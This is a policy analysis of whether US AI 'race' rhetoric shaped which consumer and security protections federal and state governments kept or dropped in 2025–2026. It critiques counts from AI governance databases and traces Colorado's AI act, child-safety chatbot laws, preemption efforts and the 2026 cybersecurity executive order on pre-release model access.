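Hung and colleagues' totals count a bill that died in committee the same as a law in force, although MIT's online dashboard can sort the documents by legislative status. The nearest published comparison is Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a two-part analysis of 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Security was the most common risk, followed by reliability and safety. More than half of the documents on security concerned cybersecurity.

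The tilt towards security therefore also appears among enacted laws, but the annual defence acts may explain it. Of the 147 documents, 111 are parts of those acts and 36 come from other laws. Because Congress passes a defence act every year, a member with an AI proposal that concerns the armed forces can regularly try to add it to that bill. A member with a proposal on hiring software has no equivalent bill. This difference would tilt enacted law towards security even if nobody in Congress had mentioned China.

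Most of these laws commission studies, fund research, bring officials and companies together or order further guidance. The Emerging Technology Observatory points out that very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. The large number of security documents is therefore poor evidence that companies face strict security rules.

Hung and colleagues also treat six years as one block, which covers the end of Trump's first term, all of Biden's and the first year of Trump's second. Their total would therefore not show the kind of change the selectivity claim predicts, such as documents on discrimination becoming common under Biden and then nearly stopping in 2025.

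AGORA excludes general law, which probably affects its counts of consumer harms the most, since older laws already cover many of them. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps they found in finance and health care may partly reflect how heavily those sectors are already regulated. The low count for discrimination could have the same cause.

The count also gives all 684 documents equal weight, so a section of a flood-forecasting law that mentions AI as a possible topic for a research fellowship counts as much as a major executive order.

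### How far to trust the scoring

The project's staff chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a pilot comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in texts with a lot of governance language, and calls the scores indicative of broad patterns. An earlier note on the initiative's *AI Governance Map* said nobody should rely on the count for "governance failure" because the model had badly misinterpreted the term. Hung and colleagues still list governance failure among the most covered risks, with 267 documents.

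Over-scoring probably inflates some risks more than others, which would distort the ratios between them. Official texts mention security constantly, so a model that scores too high has more chances to be wrong about security than about discrimination. The smaller categories are fragile because a few errors can change their results substantially. If the model misjudged five of the 17 documents that it scored as detailed on toxic content, the depth of that category would fall from 44.7 to 31.6 percent.

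A different model might also have produced a different ranking. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), a paper from Japan's AI Safety Institute, used five models to compare ten policy documents in pairs, and the results varied substantially with the choice of model. Three human experts who judged two of the pairs largely agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs. Such errors probably can't explain the four-to-one gap in mentions, but the difference in depth between weapons and discrimination, less than half a point, is too small to be meaningful.

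### Why counts can't show that race talk caused anything

One of the 24 risks, which Hung and colleagues call "competitive dynamics", is that developers or states race ahead and release unsafe systems as a result. It is mentioned in 251 documents (37 percent), though only 41 discuss it in detail. This count is a poor measure of the race argument, because a document that fits the definition warns against racing, whereas the race argument favors racing faster. If the model applied the definition loosely, it could easily have included bills that merely promise to beat China, so the 251 may contain both views.

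Even an accurate count of race language would not show whether the race argument changes which harms governments regulate. If documents that mention China covered discrimination less than others did, the reason might be that most of them were defence provisions, which would have left out discrimination anyway. A count of documents that mention a safeguard can also include orders that weaken it. To show an effect, a researcher would have to follow particular rules over time, record who used the race argument against them, and compare them with similar rules that were not opposed on those grounds.

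A document can also cover a harm in detail without having legal force. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 prominent laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks, and gave a 3 only to provisions with some means of enforcement. Roughly a dozen of the 609 scores, about 2 percent, were 3s, and nearly all of those went to two EU laws. On security and conflict, the EU's AI Act averaged 0.5 and Anthropic's voluntary safety policy averaged 2.3. These are one person's scores for a hand-picked list, but they suggest that much of the detailed writing on security consists of promises that a company can abandon at will.

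### The same words in different capitals

Counting across countries adds the difficulty that governments use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at which words keep company with "safety" in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their program slides a window fifteen words wide along each text and records which words fall inside it together. It then scores each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

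NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things. The EU treats AI as a product that must not injure people or violate their rights, the US treats it as a system that must work reliably, and China treats it as a service that must not disturb social order.

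The European result is much better supported than the American one. As the program moves through a text, each occurrence of a word falls into fifteen successive windows. "Robustness" falls into exactly fifteen windows in the American texts, so it apparently occurs there once. The runner-up, "reliability", also seems to occur once. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts and "health" about 65 times in the European ones.

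Human readers found more common ground in a 2025 study by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Researchers fluent in both languages read 44 government and company documents line by line, using an adapted version of AGORA's categories. They found at least moderate agreement between the two countries on every major risk except privacy. They had collected the documents by April 2024, and much of the American material came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

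The two findings are compatible because Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether both countries worry about a problem, while Guo and Zhang asked what each country associates with a word. Officials in Washington and Beijing can agree that users should know more about a chatbot and still disagree about what makes it safe. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 policy dialogue whose participants took the optimistic view that governments differ mostly in language and infrastructure, and less in their goals. The participants also recommended common definitions for terms whose meanings shift, such as "safety" and "security".

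These differences affect any test of the selectivity claim outside the United States. The most influential terms in Guo and Zhang's Chinese network concern generated content and its labelling. A rule that makes companies label such content can protect readers from deception and also help the state control information. China will therefore appear to favour security if a researcher files the rule under security because the text says *anquan*, and to protect consumers if the researcher files it under fraud or false content.

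Counts can also mislead when they compare different types of document. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, compared the vocabulary of the EU's AI Act with that of four of Trump's executive orders. The European text is full of words such as "compliance" and "conformity", while the American ones use "promote" and "leadership" more. This may reflect two philosophies of regulation, as Nizza argues, but two of the four orders are meant to promote exports or speed up permits for data centres, and a statute that imposes duties will use more words about compliance than orders like these. Comparing the AI Act with an American statute would be fairer, but Congress has passed nothing like it.

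Policy documents can also express rivalry while hardly naming a rival. *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) analyses the setting, characters and plot of 15 Chinese policy documents and finds almost no direct references to the United States or the EU. Yet the documents set dated targets for catching up with unnamed "developed countries" and then leading the world by 2030, mostly in economic terms. A search for "race" or "America" would have missed nearly all of this rivalry.

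## Which protections for consumers has US federal policy kept, and which has it attacked?

Tracking individual rules through Donald Trump's second term tests the selectivity claim better than counting documents does. The administration has attacked Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination more than any other consumer protection, but Trump has signed a binding law against sexual deepfakes. His advisers have also promised to leave child safety alone, though the legal texts behind it are weaker than the promise suggests. Congress has not overridden state AI laws, so they remain in force unless a state changes them.

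### The first order and the Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not mention a race, China or any consumer harm. Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance, with no exception for security. The only fault in AI systems that the order mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and officials later made the same complaint about discrimination law.

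The Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. In its opening statement, Trump calls technological dominance a national security imperative because America's competitors "race to exploit these technologies". The White House then makes the race argument explicitly, saying that private companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its lead. The plan's recommendations differ widely from harm to harm.

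| Harm | What the White House recommended | New duty on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from a federal risk guide | No |
| Privacy | Keep personal data confidential when researchers use federal datasets | No |
| Harm to children | Nothing | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Nothing new, but praise for the TAKE IT DOWN Act | No |
| Fraud | Nothing new, and a review of old consumer cases | No |
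| False or political content | Delete references to misinformation from the same guide; help courts to spot fake evidence | No |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Test frontier models with their developers; screen orders for synthetic DNA; tighten export controls on chips | No |
| Loss of control | Fund research on how to understand and control models | No |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the risk guide, which is voluntary. Cutting two topics from it removes no legal duty, but companies that follow the guide would have less reason to check for either problem.

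The review of old cases could do more damage. The White House asked for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened under Biden, to ensure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted the agency to modify or set aside past orders that imposed such a burden. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that it had accused a year earlier of helping users produce fake customer reviews.

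The plan gives far more space to security than to any consumer harm, but its security proposals are mostly tasks for the government itself, and the strict ones fall on businesses that don't build AI models. Laboratories with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the White House wanted this rule enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Export controls bind the makers of chips and chipmaking machines. The plan offers developers of frontier models testing "in partnership" with the government. The White House could therefore support these security measures without slowing the companies it wanted to win the race.

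The plan also asked federal agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but didn't say which harms a prudent law could address.

### The moratorium

Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate rejected a much blunter measure, a moratorium on state AI regulation. The House had passed a ten-year version as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate's version tied the pause to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Meta made the measure their top priority. David Sacks also supported it.

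Some members of the president's own party opposed the pause. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected that it would undermine state laws on child safety and consumer privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes her compromise with Ted Cruz, which would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed within days. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that other Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that most Republican governors wrote to Congress against the pause, as did parents of children who had died after online harms. None of these accounts mentions a Republican defending laws against algorithmic discrimination.

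The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself was among the 99. The winners also did not reject the idea of a race. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" and that the vote would allow work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". In her view, the country could keep those laws and still lead in AI.

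That November, Republican lawmakers again looked for a bill to which they could add language preempting state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and Trump turned to an executive order.

### Order 14365 names Colorado and exempts children

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025) has the most explicit race language of any of these texts. In it, Trump states that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objects that state laws create a patchwork of fifty regimes, put "ideological bias" into models, and sometimes regulate business in other states.

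The order names one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Trump complained that the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results", because a company might change its model's answers to avoid worse outcomes for a protected group. In a comment to the FTC the following summer, the State Attorneys General (2026) replied that models are not inherently unbiased, and that removing unlawful bias is "a feature, not a bug".

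Which side is right depends on what a model is supposed to predict. Suppose a company has promoted men twice as often as women who did equally good work. A model that accurately predicts promotions will favour men. Removing that preference makes it worse at predicting the company's past decisions but better at finding good workers. The White House has a stronger case where two groups differ in the outcome being predicted, such as how often they repay loans. Requiring equal approval rates would then make the model somewhat less accurate. The order treats every correction for bias as if it reduced accuracy in this way.

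Trump gave several agencies deadlines:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their federal broadband money.
- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
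- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days from Commerce's list to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

White House advisers also had to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, but it could not propose overriding those on child safety, data centres, or a state's own use of AI. The child safety exemption was added late. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, notes that it was missing from the version that circulated in November. At the signing, Sacks said of child safety laws, "we're not pushing back on that".

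The order itself gives children less protection than Sacks did, because its exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2025) could not tell whether California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner) would be on the list.

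The order did not exempt security laws. It told Commerce to look for state laws that force developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution, and state laws on frontier models rely mainly on disclosure. The White House therefore spared child safety laws but not laws meant to prevent catastrophes, which is the opposite of what the strong form of the selectivity claim predicts.

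### What the March 2026 framework would do

On 20 March 2026 the advisers delivered their proposal, about four pages of requests to Congress that the White House (2026) called a national policy framework. Little of it is directly about rivals. The White House warns that a patchwork of state laws would "hinder our national competitiveness", and asks Congress to override those that conflict with a strategy of "global AI dominance".

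Children come first in the document and get the most detailed treatment. The White House asked Congress to set rules for AI services that minors are likely to use. These services would have to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, estimate users' ages (for instance by asking parents), and give parents controls over privacy, screen time and content. Existing limits on collecting children's data would also apply to AI training. These would be binding duties on AI companies, so the White House was willing to ask for new consumer regulation despite its frequent talk of dominance.

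The framework does less for adults. In it, the White House asks Congress to strengthen existing police work against AI impersonation scams, especially those aimed at the elderly, and to "consider" a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or face, with exceptions for parody and news. The framework has no separate proposal for adults' privacy and doesn't mention discrimination. On political content, the White House is more worried about censorship, and wants to stop federal officials from pressing AI companies, for partisan reasons, to change what their systems produce. On security, it asks only that national security agencies understand frontier models well enough to plan for the dangers.

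The framework would then stop states from doing three things.

- Regulating AI development. This would hit the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. It could also block a state from making developers test a hiring model for bias before they sell it.
- Unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. In most cases an employer may reject an applicant without giving a reason. A state law that demands an explanation only when software made the choice might therefore count as an undue burden.
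- Penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. If a criminal clones a grandson's voice to rob a pensioner, the state could prosecute the criminal but not fine the company whose model made the recording.

The limit on developers' liability covers some harms that the White House says it wants to fight. If a student uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, the student is a third party, so a state might be unable to punish the developer of the model behind the app. The limit would usually not apply when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, because there is usually no third party who broke the law. But the framework advises Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in its rules to protect children, which could make it harder for bereaved families to sue.

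There is a good argument for some limit of this kind, because a developer can't foresee every misuse. A state doesn't fine a car maker when a robber uses its car to get away. The argument is weaker when a misuse is common and easy to prevent, because the developer may then be better placed than anyone else to stop it. The framework doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Free speech groups objected. The offer suggests that the White House saw protection for children as a concession it had to make to get preemption, rather than as a goal in itself. It also fits what happened with the moratorium, when a Republican senator used child safety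 to oppose a blanket ban on state AI laws.

### Congress has passed no preemption

The most serious bill of 2026 was a 4 June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and prominent members of both parties attacked it within days. Because the draft covered laws on model development, it threatened state rules on catastrophic risk more directly than state rules on how employers or landlords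 use AI.

By September legislators were more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick route to a law. Democrats then won both houses in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election, though a federal standard is possible. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises its clients that companies should prepare for more congressional investigations in the near term.

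### What the agencies did

The agencies carried out little of Order 14365 on time. Commerce's list, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all due on 11 March 2026. Six weeks later, *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) found that none had appeared.

There is no sign that Commerce has published its list since, so it is unclear which state laws, apart from Colorado's, the administration officially considers onerous. The delay also holds up the FCC, whose deadline depends on the list. Some members of Congress tried to influence the list's contents. In a letter to Commerce, the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, warned that the country risked ceding "global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party" and argued that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

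In a proposed statement published on 1 July, the FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate and objective. A company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them, which federal law forbids. The agency argues that federal law overrides any state law that forces a company to do this, and uses Colorado's act as its example (FTC, 2026). The legal argument concerns deception, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also gave the AI race as a motive. He said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence".

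That argument has several weak points. The statement covers undisclosed steering, so a company could presumably avoid deceiving anyone by telling customers that it tests its model for bias and corrects any it finds. The attorneys general add that state and federal law can apply to AI at the same time. The privacy group EPIC (2026) rejected the "false suggestion" that a company might break federal law by obeying a state AI law. Moriarty (2026) also criticizes the statement in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC took comments until 31 July, but even a final statement would only announce how the agency reads its own statute, and a court could disagree.

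The White House has also called legislators in Republican states about AI bills it dislikes, according to Axios, which compares the approach to whack-a-mole. A list of repealed laws would not include bills that fail after such calls.

In June 2026 the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication that the White House had enforced the order by suing a state or withholding money, but the Justice Department had joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado two months earlier.

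### How Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make or substantially shape important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and education. It required developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them ("deployers"), to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to disclose certain information. The legislature had earlier postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026.

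Colorado's AI act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block it, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) calls this the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Federal lawyers argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups, which could lead them to treat people differently by race or sex. The lawyers also objected that the act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

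In the department's press release, two officials gave different reasons for the intervention. Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, said that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, said the law would infect products with "woke DEI ideology". The constitutional claims follow Dhillon's reasoning much more closely, and their strength doesn't depend on competition with China.

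On 27 April a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement of the act. The judge was granting a joint request, according to LawFuel (2026), not ruling that Colorado had broken the Constitution. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the act while legislators replaced it. Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

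Colorado's new law requires transparency and documentation for automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and gives consumers certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). But it removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). A rejected job applicant will be more likely to learn that software was involved, but the employer no longer has to check beforehand whether that software treats women or older people worse. The new law is broader in one respect, because small businesses that use these tools lose the exemption they had under the old act (Alston & Bird, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

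The race argument may have helped bring down Colorado's original act. The replacement appeared a week after the Justice Department stepped in, which suggests that federal pressure mattered. But the campaign against the act began long before Order 14365. Polis signed it in 2024 with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) attributes the new law to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and people worried about its cost. Technology companies had warned that they would avoid doing business in Colorado, a threat that relied on competition between American states and would have worked just as well without a foreign rival.

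Most likely, local worries about cost had already made Colorado's act vulnerable, and the lawsuit determined when it fell. The race argument was at most a supporting reason. The lopsided votes also support this account, since Democrats control the state's legislature and few of them share the Justice Department's view of diversity programmes.

*FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that the FTC's proposed statement also criticises the revised law, even though the revision dropped the duty. The FTC is concerned that the law might lead companies to suppress accuracy without telling users. This criticism is hard to explain as an effort to speed up AI development, because sending a notice to a rejected job applicant doesn't delay any frontier model.

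### How well has child safety survived?

The clearest new federal protection is against sexual deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The act protects adults as well as children, and both the Action Plan and the 2026 framework praise it. But it regulates the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, so it is only weak evidence that the administration would accept a protection that burdens AI developers.

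Chatbot laws are a harder test because they regulate how AI companies' products must behave. States run by both parties have moved quickly. The Associated Press lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among those that passed such laws in the first half of 2026. Many of these laws give parents some control, limit what chatbots may do with minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Connecticut bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless their makers have programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behaviour and have given parents tools to manage their use.

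The administration has not sued over any of these laws, so Sacks's promise has held in practice. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) found that state regulation of AI was still growing at the end of the year. It comes from the same industry association that once used the race argument against antitrust bills. Cruz and a Democrat have even sponsored a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, that would let parents set time limits and privacy controls.

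The promise might not hold if Congress adopted the White House's framework, which exempts fewer laws than Order 14365 did. The order exempted state "child safety protections" without qualification, while the framework protects "generally applicable" laws that would apply with or without AI, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Because Connecticut's law applies only to chatbots, a company could argue that it isn't generally applicable. The company could also argue that a rule about how developers program a chatbot regulates AI development. The state could answer that the framework also mentions "particular laws to protect children". A court would probably have to decide, because the wording is unclear.

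Companies can also weaken a child safety law by helping to write it. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that Google and other technology companies are helping to draft state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. The report features Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

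A narrow definition can limit the protection a law provides. For example, a law that covers only chatbots sold as companions may miss a general assistant that a lonely teenager uses in the same way. A tally of state laws would still count the law as a new protection for children. Lawmakers can also create such exemptions without making an argument about China, so a search for language about the AI race would not find them.

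Some arguments for narrower rules are good. Ambrose (2026) makes them in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank close to the technology industry. She accepts that recent suicides and violence show a clear need for regulation, but objects that legislators are copying rules written for social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and outright bans for minors, which she says don't suit chatbots. She also warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of state laws. The report's key takeaways don't mention China.

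Ambrose's main alternative is a "child flag". A parent would mark a device as a child's once, during setup, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block any device that has it. Nobody would need to show identification to a chatbot, which is an advantage over age checks that collect adults' personal information to identify children. She also wants rules for conversations about suicide, disclosure of paid content, and better parental controls.

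The flag is optional, however, so it doesn't protect a child whose parents don't know about it or who borrows someone else's phone. Parental controls have the same gap. Rules about how a chatbot responds to talk of suicide are more dependable, because they can protect a teenager whose parents have noticed nothing. ITIF wants less age checking than the White House, which asked Congress for "age assurance" on services that minors are likely to use. The administration has therefore not simply adopted the industry's position on child safety.

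### The fate of each consumer harm

The codes below separate laws in force from proposals, because the White House has asked Congress for much more than Congress has passed. They also record who made each decision.

| Harm | Rule | Who acted | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Colorado's duty to prevent it | Colorado legislature, under federal pressure | Dropped |
| Discrimination | Colorado's notices and consumer rights | Colorado legislature | Newly added, from January 2027 |
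| Privacy | A general federal law for adults | Nobody | No rule to code |
| Harm to children | State chatbot laws | States | Newly added |
| Harm to children | Federal duties on AI services | White House | Proposed only |
| Sexual deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Congress and Trump | Newly added |
| Fraud | General laws against fraud and deception | Nobody | Kept as binding |
| Fraud | FTC order against Rytr | FTC | Dropped |
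| False or political content | References to misinformation in NIST's guide | White House | Deletion recommended; always voluntary |
| False or political content | Federal right against digital replicas | White House | Proposed only |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act alone refutes the strong form of the selectivity claim. The weaker form fits better, because discrimination, the harm the claim's defenders usually name, is the only one here that the White House, the Justice Department and the FTC have all singled out. The classification of Colorado is the most disputable, because a state legislature repealed the duty, and it had wanted to change the act for two years. If the repeal doesn't count as federal policy, the federal campaign against discrimination law consists of one executive order, one intervention in a private lawsuit and one proposed statement, none of which has struck down a state law.

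## Which security measures has the US government accepted, and in what form?

During Trump's second term the federal government has accepted measures against hacking, against biological and chemical weapons, and against AI models that act outside their makers' control, but it has imposed almost none of them on the companies that build the models. Federal agencies must protect their own computers, and chipmakers need licences for certain exports. With model developers, the government has mostly relied on requests for early access, audits and incident reports. The race argument helps explain this, because in May 2026 the president gave it as his reason for refusing to sign a security order.

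### Mythos makes hacking a White House problem

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A criminal could use it to break into a bank, but the bank could also use it to find and fix its weaknesses first. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that plans for a new order on AI and cybersecurity followed.

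Epoch AI later found, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Even a gain in exploitation alone gave officials reason to hurry, because open models have recently matched the hacking skills of closed ones within four to seven months. Banks and hospitals had only about that long to make repairs before anyone could download a similar tool.

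Mythos was awkward for people who make the race argument because the danger came from an American company, not a Chinese one. Slowing such models down might reduce the United States' lead, but releasing them without warning could expose American banks. Officials settled on early access, which would let the government and the operators of important systems use a new model for defence before most people had it. Anthropic had already done much the same with Mythos voluntarily.

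### The cancelled signing

By May the White House had a draft order under which developers would give the government access to their most capable hacking models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, but he cancelled the event hours beforehand.

"We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". David Sacks, who was still influential after leaving his post as White House AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns about the draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump was not keen on the draft either.

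### What the June order does

Trump signed a revised version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a five-step process.

1. Security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
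3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, though many summaries describe it as a review before public release. If those partners then had the model for a month, the public would get it about two months after the government did.

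The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. Trump also said these provisions do not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Axios, Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for that sentence. Congress can still create a licence, but an agency can't use this part of the order to do so.

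The compulsory parts of the order apply to the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to issue directives that civilian agencies must follow to protect their systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily work together to find and fix flaws.

Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including under identity fraud and wire fraud laws. This could help some consumers, since hackers often steal money or identities. But the order prioritizes fraud cases only when they involve illegal access to a computer, so it would not prioritize the case of a criminal who clones a grandson's voice to defraud a pensioner by phone.

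The order also differs from most consumer law in its secrecy. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that a classified process could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. O'Brien quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that giving the NSA's director so much discretion would let officials "weaponize" the order against companies they dislike. Anthropic was an obvious candidate because it was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

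### How much did the race argument change?

The reasons for a policy are usually hard to establish, as the Justice Department's two explanations for its Colorado lawsuit showed. The May episode is unusually direct evidence because the president refused to sign a particular security text and said the same day that he was protecting the American lead. Observers can also compare the text he refused with the one he signed. His use of the race as a reason to reject a security measure is enough to refute the strong form of the selectivity claim.

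The comparison also suggests that the argument's effect was small. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds only two notable differences between the versions. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials whom the agencies must consult. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the versions nearly identical. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks delayed the order but lost on the larger issue, since the government still decides which models to cover.

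Accounts differ on whether the May draft was voluntary. BGR and O'Brien both say it was. Axios writes of "stricter requirements" and credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. The accounts are consistent if some officials wanted compulsory reviews but never got them into the draft. In that case, the race argument may have had its largest effect on an unpublished rule, and comparing the two texts would not reveal it.

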